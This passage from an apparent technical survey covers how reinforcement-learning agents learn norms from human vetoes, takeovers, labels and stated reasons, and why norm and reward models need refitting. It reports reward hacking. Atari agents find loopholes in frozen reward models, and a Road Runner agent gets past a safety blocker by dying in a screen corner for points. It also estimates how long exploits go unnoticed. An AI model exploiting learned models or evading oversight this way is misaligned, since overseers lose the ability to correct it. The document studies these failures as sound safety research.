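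The number of episodes also understates the work in the harder tasks. In Point Goal the robot touches small obstacles only briefly, so a single label for a whole episode gives very little information about which moment was wrong. The script therefore labelled every step, producing nearly 8 million labels. A person could mark whole stretches of a recording at once, but would still have to find each brief contact. Three driving tasks also needed step-by-step labels. The untrained car drove so dangerously that the evaluator would have rejected every long segment, and coarse labels are informative only if the agent behaves acceptably some of the time.

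Relabelling doesn't prevent the first instance of a harm, because the agent acts before anyone judges the action. The novelty rule could also let the agent repeat a harm, because it counts states and ignores actions. Chirra and colleagues left actions out because performance got worse when they counted state-action pairs. A new action usually leads to new states, which will attract the evaluator's attention, but a forbidden action that leads straight back to familiar states may go unreviewed.

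Chirra and colleagues also noticed that the policy avoids whatever the model wrongly flags, so no new feedback arrives to clear the error, whereas it does try what the model wrongly permits, which lets the evaluator correct the mistake. They suggested this to explain why agents became too cautious when the software kept only the feedback from roughly the last two rounds. For enforcing a norm, it is reassuring that the policy tries the violations the model misses, provided the software then shows them to somebody.

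In one experiment the norm model was also useful after the team froze it. They trained it on the behaviour of a simple point-shaped robot, leaving out information about the robot's own body, and then used it to train a dog-like robot from scratch. On two tasks the dog-like robot committed slightly fewer violations than one trained on the true costs, but earned about a fifth to a quarter less reward.

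### Taking the controls

A takeover shows the agent what to do as well as what not to do. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, tested takeovers in a driving simulator. A person holds a steering wheel and watches the agent drive. When they see danger coming, they press a paddle and drive the car themselves until it is safe. At each step of the takeover, the software records both the action the agent proposed and the action the person took.

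The agent receives no task reward. It learns entirely from the takeovers and from the stretches in between, by maximising

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *H* − *Q*ⁱⁿᵗ(*s*, *a*).

- *Q* estimates how desirable action *a* is in state *s*. Training raises it for the person's action, lowers it for the action the person rejected, and passes these values back to the states that came before.
- *H*, the entropy, measures how varied the agent's choices are. It encourages the agent to keep exploring wherever the person leaves it alone.
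- *Q*ⁱⁿᵗ estimates the future cost of takeovers. It is the nearest thing here to a norm model, because it scores an action by the human disagreement it is likely to lead to.

The agent receives a penalty for a takeover only at the takeover's first step, because that is when its action prompted the person to intervene. The penalty is 1 − cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the agent's action and the person's, with each action treated as an arrow. Suppose an action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for the pedals. If the agent accelerates straight ahead and the person brakes, the arrows point in opposite directions and the penalty is 2. If both brake hard and the person steers slightly further to the right, the penalty is less than 0.01.

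The person drove for about 8,300 of the 30,000 training steps. The trained agent then drove alone on 50 simulated roads it had not seen and reached its destination in 83% of episodes. The best conventional method, which learned from a hand-written reward, reached 82%, but it took a million steps and had about 2,760 collisions during training, compared with about 30 under human supervision. The human driver succeeded in 98% of episodes. An agent that only imitated an hour of recorded human driving succeeded in 1%, so the gain came from correcting the agent in situations its own driving had created, or from how it learned from those corrections, rather than from human data alone.

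The agent also picked up a habit from its overseers. People usually rescue a car by slowing it down, and the trained agent drove slowly and often gave way.

### The car that would not move

Li and colleagues also trained agents with two other versions of the takeover cost.

| Cost of a takeover | Return in testing | Collisions per episode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled by disagreement | 349 | 0.79 | 83% |
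| Flat cost of 1 | 23 | 0.42 | 0% |
| None | 85 | 1.07 | 0% |

Without a penalty for takeovers, the agent drove straight towards the edge of the road. This worked in training because the person took over every time, but in testing there was no one to do so. *Q* is based on the joint record of agent and person, so the agent's policy got credit for the person's driving. This differs from exploiting a false negative, since the person recognised the bad action and the agent benefited from the rescue.

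With a flat cost, the agent stayed at its starting point. Li and colleagues attribute this to people taking over late. By the time the person presses the paddle, the agent may have detected the danger and begun to brake, so the flat cost penalises the correct action. After enough of these mistimed penalties, the agent can't learn to drive properly. With the scaled cost, a late takeover adds almost no penalty when the agent and the person are both braking.

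Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024, *HAIM-DRL*) repeated the test with a similar method that also penalises the agent for disturbing the traffic behind it. Their full method reached 85% success, but when every takeover carried the same penalty, their agent also learned to stay at its starting point. They thought mistimed takeovers might be the reason. They ran the same-penalty version only once, so it supports the earlier result but adds little evidence about the cause.

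The lack of a task reward probably contributed, since a parked car rarely gives anyone a reason to take over and the objective doesn't directly reward it for reaching its destination. Pronovost and colleagues' landing craft stayed away from the ground for much the same reason. The parked car also had the fewest collisions of the three agents in the table, which is another case where counting accidents is misleading.

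Success fell to about 40% in both studies when the person took over less often and drove for longer each time. Short, frequent takeovers gave the agent more first steps to learn from.

### Takeovers on a real robot arm

Newer methods use takeovers alongside a task reward. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm to press a bell, push a ball and move a sandbag, while an operator could override its movements with a three-dimensional mouse. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the arm did the task. Without the operator's preferences, the arm tended to rush towards the bell and move sideways near it instead of pressing from above, which risked tipping the bell over.

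The software stores each corrected step as a preference for the operator's action over the one the policy proposed. Training then moves the policy towards the first and away from the second. A learned gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the state, controls how strongly. In states where the operator intervened, training moves the gate towards

σ( *Q*(*s*, operator's action) − *Q*(*s*, policy's current action) ),

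where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into 0.5. Where nobody intervened, training pushes the gate towards 0. A correction therefore loses influence as the policy improves, and an old takeover doesn't hold back a policy that has since found something better. Mo and colleagues report high success rates on all three tasks, with faster learning and much less human intervention than earlier methods required.

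The gate is less suitable for norms that conflict with the task. Its *Q* estimates future task reward, so the formula weakens the operator's correction when a forbidden action earns more, and weakens it most when the agent has the most to gain from an exploit. With a reward of at most 1, the effect is small. A forbidden action worth 0.2 more than the correction lowers the gate's target from 0.5 to 0.45. If a different task made the forbidden action worth 5 more, the target would fall below 0.01 and the correction would hardly count.

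### Naming the broken obligation

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that can use the reasons given for a correction. A moral judge, who may be a person or a program, watches for violations and reports what the agent ought to have done and the fact that made it obligatory. The software turns the report into a rule of the form "if this fact holds, do that". The set of rules, with an order of priority among them, is the norm model. Before each action, the software checks which facts hold, works out which rules apply and removes the actions that would break them. The logic comes from the philosopher John Horty.

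Their example is a small grid world with a shore to the north, a shore to the south and a narrow bridge between them. The agent must carry a parcel across. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent steps onto a bridge square where somebody is standing, it pushes that person in. Starting from an empty set of rules, its education could go like this:

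1. Somebody falls into the water and the agent carries on with its delivery. The judge reports that it should have rescued them, because a person was drowning. The software adds the rule "person drowning: rescue".
2. The agent pushes somebody off the bridge. The judge reports that it should have waited, because a person was on the bridge. The software adds "person on the bridge: wait".
3. Now one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge, in the agent's way. Both rules apply, no action satisfies both, and neither has priority. The software chooses between them at random. Suppose it chooses to wait.
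4. The judge reports that the agent should have rescued the person, because they were drowning. The rule already exists, so the software only ranks it above the one the agent followed. From now on, rescue comes first whenever the two conflict.

A single correction can cover many states because a rule's condition is a fact that can be true in many of them. Suppose the agent can stand on any of 40 squares and a person can be drowning in any of 20. That makes 800 states, and the rule from the first step applies in all of them. A classifier that received one label for one of those states might or might not generalise to the other 799, and nobody would know without testing it.

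This only works if the agent has the facts. Baum and colleagues assume that it receives a correct list of the morally relevant facts in each state and knows which actions fulfil which obligation. If a real robot's camera missed the person in the water, no rule would apply. Repeating the correction wouldn't help, because the robot would already have the rule and the false negative would come from its perception.

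Contradictory corrections cause more trouble. Suppose that after the fourth step another judge reports that the agent should have waited, because a person was on the bridge. The software now ranks waiting above rescuing but also keeps the earlier, opposite ranking. The theory doesn't permit such a circle, but if a programmer applied the published definitions as written, each rule would defeat the other, neither would bind the agent, and it would be free to continue with its delivery. Further complaints of the same kind would change nothing, because an update only ranks the named rule above the rules the agent acted on, and here it acted on none. A statistical norm model would at least reach a compromise between the two judgements. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work.

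### What happened when the agent was built

The 2024 proposal had no experiments. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built the agent and tested it in the bridge world. A program acted as the judge, so the corrections were always consistent. After 100 episodes of feedback, the agent had learned both rules and the intended priority. In 1,000 test episodes, it delivered the parcel every time and rescued somebody in all 631 episodes in which somebody ended up in the water. It pushed somebody off the bridge in 44 episodes, the same number in which it detected a conflict between its obligations.

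Those 44 cases show the drawback of a rule that covers every case with the same facts. For comparison, Dargasz trained another agent on a weighted sum of rewards for delivering, rescuing and not pushing. It learned that it could let the person on the bridge move on and still reach the drowning person in time. Over 1,000 episodes, it pushed nobody and rescued people in all 874 episodes that required it. But it had learned the exact timing of one small world, and even went to where a person was going to fall in and waited there.

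The rules also ignore probabilities. Dargasz started the agent repeatedly in the dilemma from the third step, with a 50% chance that a collision would push the person into the water and a 10% chance at each step that the drowning person would die. In 1,000 attempts, the agent completed 761 rescues and pushed somebody into the water 456 times. When the chance of drowning rose to 30% per step, it completed only 413 rescues and pushed somebody into the water 450 times. Its priorities didn't change because the facts on its list were the same. Dargasz argues that the ranking is still reasonable for a judge who doesn't know the odds, but accepts that figures like these may lead people to object to it.

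The most useful finding for an overseer is that the agent could have the right rules and still misbehave. Separate neural networks, trained on rewards that Dargasz had written by hand, turned its obligations into movements. The bridge network was penalised only when the agent pushed somebody, so it let the agent walk onto an occupied bridge, which the judge counted as a violation. The agent ignored the judge's repeated objections because it already had the correct rule. Similarly, the judge required the agent to save whoever had fallen in first, but the rescue network learned to save the nearest person. In one case the agent pushed a second person into the water on its way to the first, then rescued the second person before the first.

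Even after someone corrects an agent's reasons, the agent can still behave wrongly if a separate reward determines what counts as fulfilling them. To prevent this, someone would also have to correct the behaviour, with labels or takeovers.

### The four forms side by side

| Form | Information in one correction | Attention needed | Is harm prevented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | A yes or no on one proposed action | Constant, until a blocker takes over | Yes, if one safe action is enough to avoid it |
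| Relabelling | A yes or no on a step, a segment or an episode | Between rounds of training, at the person's own pace | No, the agent only learns from it |
| Takeover | The rejected action and a better one, for every step of the takeover | Constant, with hands on the controls | Mostly, if the person reacts in time |
| Stated reason | An obligation and the fact behind it, for all states where that fact holds | Enough to notice each violation and explain it | Not the first time; afterwards the rule restricts the agent's actions |

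## Why the norm model must be refitted to current behaviour

Any of these corrections, if gathered before training starts, would describe how the agent behaves at that point, and training is meant to change that behaviour. Fitting the norm model to them once and then freezing it would save the overseer's time and give the policy a fixed target, but the model would not be fitted to the agent's later behaviour.

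### Frozen models in Atari games

The earliest clear evidence comes from reward models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari video games without showing them the score. A person watched pairs of one- or two-second clips of the agent's play and chose the better clip in each pair. These comparisons continued throughout training, and the software kept refitting a reward model to them.

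In one variant, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning. A program made the choices using the true score, so human error played no part, but the agent performed poorly. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. They explained that the agent encounters different situations as it learns, so a model fitted to early play captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses most points, so the early clips probably showed many points being lost and hardly any being won.

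Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, extended the method to nine games and added recordings of expert play. They used up to 6,800 comparisons per run, 500 of them before the main training began. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run in each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch.

The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still being refitted, although its task should have been easier because its reward model was fully trained from the first step. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The reward model's score kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes in the model.

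This is stronger evidence against freezing than the Pong rallies are. Christiano and colleagues froze a model trained only on early play, whereas Ibarz and colleagues' frozen models were trained on labels from an entire successful run, but none on the new agent's behaviour. The Pong blocker of Saunders and colleagues worked on agents it had not been trained on, but its norm depended on little more than the position of a paddle.

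Agents also exploited models that were still being refitted. The game score sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. But Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen models. They argued that annotators can penalize an exploit in their labels as soon as it becomes common in the agent's play.

A program supplied the labels in most of these runs too. Agents trained on contractors' labels did better than those trained on the program's labels only in Beamrider. They did about as well in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of comparisons, which seriously hurt performance only in Montezuma's Revenge.

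The human labellers also rewarded behaviour they thought looked promising. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which don't affect the game score, and the agent became passive. The evidence for refitting therefore comes mainly from experiments in which the new labels were correct.

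### Why more of the old labels may not help

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that a reward model has a generalisation gap if it predicts human preferences less well on the optimised policy's behaviour than on the behaviour in its training data. The same definition applies to a norm model if we replace "preferences" with "judgments of what is acceptable".

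Such a gap can come from too little data. The hypothetical delivery robot's norm model might have been able to store the right label for every shortcut, but nobody had labelled shortcut 37. The robot occasionally tried that shortcut early on, so labelling more of its early behaviour would eventually have covered it.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a cause that no amount of old data can remove. They studied reward models for chatbots, but their argument applies to any model that people fit to one policy's behaviour and then use on another's. In terms of a norm model, it goes like this:

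1. People label the behaviour of the starting policy, and engineers fit a norm model to the labels. They choose it from a class of models, such as all the settings of one neural network. The class contains no model that matches human judgment exactly.
2. As the number of labels grows, the fitted model approaches the one that makes the smallest average error on the starting policy's behaviour. Call it *m*(old).
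3. Training changes the policy. The verdicts that matter now are those on the new policy's behaviour, and another model in the class, *m*(new), makes the smallest average error there.
4. Write *L*(*m*) for the average error of a model *m* on the new policy's behaviour. Then *L*(*m*(old)) ≥ *L*(*m*(new)), simply because *m*(new) is the model that minimises *L*.
5. Typically the two sides are equal only before the policy has changed. Further labels on the old behaviour bring the fitted model closer to *m*(old), which is the wrong target, so the gap remains.

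Suppose a hospital robot always moves briskly and chooses between two routes. This pace is acceptable in the service corridor but not on the ward. The norm model takes only the robot's speed as input, so it must give the same output for both routes. At first the robot uses the corridor in 90% of episodes and the ward in 10%. "Permit" is then wrong in 10% of episodes and "forbid" in 90%, so the best fit is to permit.

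The ward is the shorter route, and nothing stops the robot from using it. After some training, the robot crosses the ward in 80% of episodes. The model that permits a brisk pace is now wrong 80% of the time, while one that forbids it would be wrong only 20%. A million more labels from the early period would have the same nine-to-one ratio, so engineers who fitted a model to them would again choose "permit".

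The argument relies heavily on its first step. If the norm model also received the robot's location, the class would contain a model that is right on both routes, and training on enough old labels would find it. Ackermann and colleagues assume that human judgment is generally too complicated for any model in the class to match, which seems a safe assumption for most norms outside a video game.

### Reweighting the old labels

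New labels on the new behaviour would solve the problem, but Ackermann and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost and delay of collecting them. Their remedy is to reuse the old labels and count each one according to how common that behaviour has become. For a single action *a* in state *s*, the weight is

*w* = π(new)(*a* | *s*) / π(old)(*a* | *s*),

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that a policy chooses *a* in *s*. Their own labels compare two chatbot responses, *a* and *b*, to the same prompt *s*, so they multiply the ratios for both:

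*w* = [π(new)(*a* | *s*) × π(new)(*b* | *s*)] / [π(old)(*a* | *s*) × π(old)(*b* | *s*)].

In the hospital, a label on the corridor route gets a weight of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and a label on the ward route gets 0.8/0.1, or 8. Out of 100 old labels, the 90 from the corridor now count as 20 and the 10 from the ward count as 80. These proportions match the new behaviour, so the refitted model forbids the brisk pace, and the refit requires no new labels.

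Reweighting works less well when the new behaviour was rare in the old data. Suppose the robot originally crossed the ward once in 10,000 episodes and the overseer labelled 1,000 episodes. There is a 90% chance that none of those labels is from the ward, in which case reweighting can't help. If exactly one is, its weight is 8,000, against a total of about 200 for the other 999. The verdict then depends on that one label, and if the overseer got it wrong, the refitted model will be wrong too.

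Ackermann and colleagues' error bound limits how far the reweighted model can fall short of the best one in its class. The bound grows in proportion to the largest possible weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. If the largest weight rises tenfold, keeping the same guarantee takes about a hundred times as many labels. The behaviours with the largest weights are those that training has made much more common, and an exploit is likely to be among them.

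The weight is harder to calculate for an agent that acts over many steps, such as a robot, because its policy also affects which states it reaches. Its designers would have to estimate how much more often it visits each state. For a chatbot, the probabilities of the responses are enough, because its policy doesn't affect which prompt it receives.

### How well reweighting worked

In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a deliberately small reward model, reweighting worked as the theory predicts. The original reward model became inaccurate as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then fell. With reweighting, the policy came close to the optimum in three stages.

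The main experiments used language models that summarised posts or answered short requests. A larger reward model, instead of human judges, labelled the data and evaluated the results. Summaries from a small model that Ackermann and colleagues trained three times beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% after standard training. Across six combinations of model and task, the improvement ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points.

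It is less clear that the weights were responsible. Standard training penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point, to keep it where the reward model is accurate. Ackermann and colleagues moved this reference point to the latest policy each time they refitted the reward model, and tested that change separately in single runs.

| Method | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
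| Standard training | 59.6% |
| Standard training, with the agent's estimates of future reward reset | 60.0% |
| Original reward model, with the reference point moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model refitted once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model refitted twice | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point while leaving the reward model unchanged gave about two-thirds of the total gain. None of these runs refitted the reward model with equal weights, which would have isolated the effect of the weighting.

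The weights were also very mild. Large weights make the fit unstable, so Ackermann and colleagues capped each ratio at 10 and then raised it to the power of 0.001. As a result, no pair of responses could get a weight above about 1.002, and a pair would lose a tenth of its weight only if it became about 10⁴⁶ times less likely. The toy problem used the raw weights, so it demonstrates the principle better.

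Refitting more often than every 100,000 training samples gave worse results. The agent's estimates of future reward are inaccurate for a while after each change of reward model, which Ackermann and colleagues suspected was the reason. The same could happen with a norm model whose verdicts affect the reward, so refitting after every correction may not be ideal.

Other recent methods also adapt the reward model without new human labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes one that takes the policy's internal activations as an extra input, so its scores can change as the policy changes. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) presents another that improves the reward model at every training step, using groups of responses the current policy has just produced. Both methods may make better use of existing human judgments, but if nobody has judged anything like shortcut 37, neither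 has an obvious way to identify it as forbidden.

### Labelling the states the learner visits

The standard method for collecting new labels is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which comes from imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* to correct a weakness of plain imitation, which learns only from the states the expert visits.

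Suppose a learner makes the wrong choice in a fraction ε of the expert's states, and a run lasts *T* steps. After one mistake it may be in a state the expert never visited, where it has learned nothing and may get every remaining step wrong. It has *T* chances to make the first mistake, and each can lead to up to *T* more. If the cost of a step is between 0 and 1, this gives

cost of learner ≤ cost of expert + *T*²ε.

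With ε at 0.001, a 100-step run can cost up to 10 more than the expert's, and a 200-step run up to 40 more. In some problems, the extra cost does grow this fast.

DAgger lets the learner make its mistakes and asks the expert what to do about them:

1. The expert performs the task, and the software trains a first policy to copy the recorded actions.
2. The learner performs the task under its current policy.
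3. The expert labels each state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The software adds these labels to all the earlier ones and trains the next policy on the whole pool.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and at the end the designers keep the policy that does best in validation.

Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, at least one policy in the sequence satisfies

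cost of learner ≤ cost of expert + *uT*ε(pool) + a constant.

Here ε(pool) is the error of the best single policy on the states from all rounds, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. When mistakes are easy to recover from, *u* is small, and the extra cost grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*². If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears. The number of rounds the proof requires grows roughly with *u* times *T*.

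In practice, DAgger needed few rounds. Ross and colleagues had a person teach a program to steer a kart round a floating track in a racing game, with about 1,000 labelled images per round. Plain imitation didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were so similar that none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

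The same thing happened in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the plain imitator never learned what to do when right against one, and it often got stuck there. DAgger's learner also got stuck in the early rounds, but it then received labels for those states.

### From copying an expert to optimising against a model

A separate policy trains against the norm model and chooses the actions, whereas DAgger's learner chooses its own. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) extended DAgger to a case with the same structure as the norm model's. Its learned model predicted how a simulated helicopter would respond to its controls, and an optimiser then searched for the controller that performed best according to the model.

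They noticed the same danger as with a norm model. If the data contain few examples of some manoeuvre, the model may greatly underestimate its cost, and the optimiser will then favour that manoeuvre. For a model that engineers fit once, they proved that

cost of learned policy ≤ cost of any other policy + optimiser's error + ½ (*c*(learned) + *c*(other)) × *H* × ε,

where ε is the model's average error on its training data, and *H* is a constant that depends on the range of costs and how far ahead they count. The number *c*(learned) is the largest ratio between how often the learned policy takes an action in a state and how often that combination occurs in the training data. It is much the same ratio as Ackermann and colleagues' weight. Nobody knows it in advance, and it can be arbitrarily large, so even a tiny ε guarantees very little.

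Their alternative works in rounds. Half of each round's data comes from the current policy and half from a fixed source of sensible behaviour, such as an expert's flights. For the best policy in the sequence, the bound becomes

cost ≤ cost of any other policy + optimiser's error + *c*(other) × *H* × (error of the best model in the class + regret).

The term *c*(learned) has gone because the model now receives data from wherever the policy goes. The term *c*(other) remains, but it is small if the fixed source resembles the good policy that the designers hope to match. Regret is the extra error from having to choose each model before seeing the next round's data, and it tends to zero as the rounds accumulate.

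In the hovering task, the method learned to fly well with all three fixed sources that Ross and Bagnell tried, while fitting the model just once worked with only one of them. An older method that used expert flights only in the first round improved at first, then levelled off. A norm model probably needs a similar balance. As Chirra and colleagues noticed, a policy avoids whatever the model wrongly forbids, so labels on its own behaviour will not correct those errors, but labels on a steady supply of acceptable conduct could.

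### The regret argument for a norm model

Neither of these papers deals with norms, so what follows is an extension of their reasoning and not a theorem from either of them. Suppose training takes *N* rounds. In round *i*, the policy trains and acts under norm model *m*ᵢ, and the overseer then labels a random sample of what it did. Engineers add the labels to the pool and fit the next model to all of them. Let *L*ᵢ(*m*) be the average error of a model *m* on the behaviour of round *i*. A fitting method has no regret, in the technical sense, if

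(1/*N*) Σ *L*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ) ≤ min over *m* of (1/*N*) Σ *L*ᵢ(*m*) + γ(*N*), where γ(*N*) tends to 0.

The left-hand side is the average error of the models in use, each measured on behaviour that arose after engineers had fitted it. The right-hand side is the average error of the single best model in the class, which engineers could identify only afterwards, plus the regret γ(*N*). For the most favourable loss functions, the regret shrinks almost as fast as 1/*N*.

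The definition doesn't require the rounds to resemble one another, which is the important feature for norms. Each round can be the worst possible one for the current model, so the definition covers a policy that training steers towards the model's errors.

Two corrections closed both gaps in the delivery robot's norm model. If each takes one round, the model is wrong in nearly every episode of the first two rounds and makes no errors after that. Its average error is about 20% over 10 rounds and 2% over 100, and it keeps falling towards zero, the error of the best model in the class. A frozen model would be wrong in nearly every episode of every round.

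Pooling the old and new labels matters because a model fitted only to the newest ones might make number 37 available again once the other gap had closed. The policy could then alternate between the two indefinitely.

The guarantee requires the overseer to label the current behaviour correctly in every round, and to label enough of it, because a small sample adds its own error. With 100 independent labels in each of 100 rounds, this error adds about 0.024 to Ross and colleagues' bound at 95% confidence, for a loss between 0 and 1. A guarantee that loose is of little use for a norm that the agent may break only once in 10,000 actions.

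The proofs also require a no-regret fitting method, and the standard ones work for convex losses, which have no false minima where fitting can get stuck. Neural network losses aren't convex, so for most real norm models the argument gives a reason to expect improvement but doesn't prove it. Experience with language models is broadly encouraging. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, though the gains shrink each time.

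Even if every condition holds, the result limits only an average. The delivery robot's 2% average over 100 rounds comes from two rounds in which it broke the norm almost constantly and 98 in which it didn't break it at all. The last round may also be a bad one, because DAgger's guarantee applies only to the best policy in the sequence or to one that the designers pick at random from it. Ross and Bagnell found that the last policy often did equally well, but they could guarantee this only if the policy's behaviour converges. It would be safer to test several pairs of policy and norm model on newly labelled behaviour, choose the best pair and stop training there.

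The early rounds are also likely to be the worst, because the pool is still small. When the learner drove the kart off the track, the game put it back in the middle, so the mistake did little harm. For more harmful mistakes, DAgger has an option in which the expert controls some of the actions at first and fewer in each later round. Vetoes and takeovers can protect the early rounds of norm training in a similar way. Without such protection, the regret argument suits norms for which a single breach does little harm and only the total matters, but not norms that the agent must never break.

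Finally, low regret means only that the models in use do nearly as well as the best model in their class, which may itself be bad. The hospital robot's norm model takes speed as its only input. If it permits a brisk pace, the robot can hurry through the ward, and if it forbids one, the robot has to crawl along an empty corridor. Refitting can switch between these two errors but can't remove both. Ross and Bagnell point out that their method at least reveals such a failure, because either it finds a good policy or no model in the class fits the pooled data well. A model fitted only once can have a low training error and still produce a bad policy. With pooled labels from every round, the hospital's engineers would see that neither rule fits, and they could add the robot's location as an input.

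## Whether retraining keeps pace with an exploiting policy

The regret argument counts errors by round, but an overseer also needs to know how long each round lasts and what the agent does during it. Saunders and colleagues had this problem in Road Runner, the third of their Atari games, where breaking the norm earned points.

### An exploit in Road Runner

The player is a bird that a coyote chases along a road. The bird earns points for eating birdseed and for knocking the coyote out. Saunders and colleagues counted losing a life on the first level as a catastrophe. That mostly happens when the coyote touches the bird, which a player can easily prevent by running away.

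An agent that hasn't yet mastered the second level can still earn more by dying at exactly the right moment, because the game then makes the bird repeat part of the first level. Researchers already knew that agents discover this trick, and the blocker was meant to rule it out by preventing every death on the first level.

An early version of the blocker stopped the usual form of the trick, and deaths were very rare at first. After 16 million frames, the death rate had climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the agent had found another way to die for points. It moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The blocker presumably failed to stop this because that position looks unlike any other in the game.

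The death rate had also jumped a few times before this, but the score fell each time, so training did not reinforce what the agent was doing. The deaths in the corner persisted because they raised the score. In Pong, where no agent ever got past the blocker, the ordinary game gave no points for entering the forbidden zone.

Saunders and colleagues then looked for labelling mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker. They spent 20 minutes correcting the mistakes and retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for an agent without oversight.

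This repair cleaned the old labels and added no new ones. It shows that labelling mistakes had caused much of the trouble, but it doesn't test online correction, because nobody labelled the agent's behaviour in the corner and added it to the data. Saunders and colleagues had suggested further rounds of labelling for that purpose but never tried them. The repaired blocker still let the agent die about once every 10,000 frames.

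### What a delay costs

If the game runs at 60 frames per second and the agent keeps training while its overseers correct the labels, it plays 72,000 frames in 20 minutes and, at 0.002 deaths per frame, dies about 144 times. The actual number of deaths was probably higher, because 0.002 is an average. Once the agent had found the exploit, its death rate was closer to 0.005, which would mean up to 360 deaths. The agent probably also trained faster than 60 frames per second, because 16 million frames at that speed would take 74 hours, and Saunders and colleagues give 12 to 24 hours for this whole phase.

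Pausing training avoids these deaths, but not those that happen before anyone notices the exploit. At the same speed and death rate, 432 deaths occur if the overseer takes an hour to notice, and more than 10,000 if the overseer takes a day. Deaths in Road Runner are obvious, but most false negatives are harder to find because the norm model's records list them as acceptable actions.

Three durations therefore matter: the time *F* that the policy takes to find a new exploit after a repair, the time *D* before somebody notices it, and the time *R* that the repair takes. If training continues throughout, the agent spends this share of it exploiting the model:

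(*D* + *R*) / (*F* + *D* + *R*).

Pausing training during repairs removes *R* from both the numerator and the denominator. If *F* is 74 hours, as in Road Runner at 60 frames per second, and the overseer takes a day to notice each exploit, the agent spends about 24% of its training exploiting the model. Noticing within an hour cuts that to about 1%. But if the policy needed only an hour to find each exploit, the agent would spend half its training exploiting the model even with an overseer who noticed within an hour.

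### Four rounds of refitting

Researchers have tested repeated refitting more thoroughly on reward models. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model in four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human judge and picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these choices, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps.

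After one round, a policy that had moved far from its starting point collapsed, and its answers received a negative average score from the large model. After four rounds, the average score stayed positive at similar distances, and the small reward model's scores matched the large model's much more closely. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Some exploitation remained after the fourth round in every training setup the team tried.

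Pooling the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Part of the advantage probably comes from having more labels, since by the fourth round the pool held four times as many as either alternative.

Resetting the policy to the original language model each round and training it again against the refitted reward model was the most reliable choice. When the team instead continued from the latest policy, that policy exploited the reward model again in the second round, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. A comparison that handled the labels the same way but reset the policy improved every round.

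Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover to long training, which had narrowed the range of answers the policy gave. In their account, the policy rarely produced the better answers that the improved reward model would have scored highly. They also tried starting each round from a blend of the old starting point and the latest policy. This improved the average score over the rounds, but the runs that had exploited the reward model most heavily still did not recover.

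The delivery robot could get stuck in the same way. By the time the overseer marks shortcut 37 as forbidden, the robot may take it in nearly every episode and rarely try the permitted route. If the norm model blocks flagged actions, the violations stop at once, but the robot delivers nothing until it explores again. If the model only subtracts a penalty from the reward, the violations continue until the policy changes. A reset removes the habit in both cases but discards everything else the robot has learned since its starting point.

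### When the policy drifts within hours

Some policies change too quickly for human corrections to keep pace. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator against a reward model that scores the generator's internal, still noisy representation of a video. The training signal passes directly from the reward model into the generator and shows how to change each part of that representation to raise the score, so the generator doesn't have to find a high score by trial and error.

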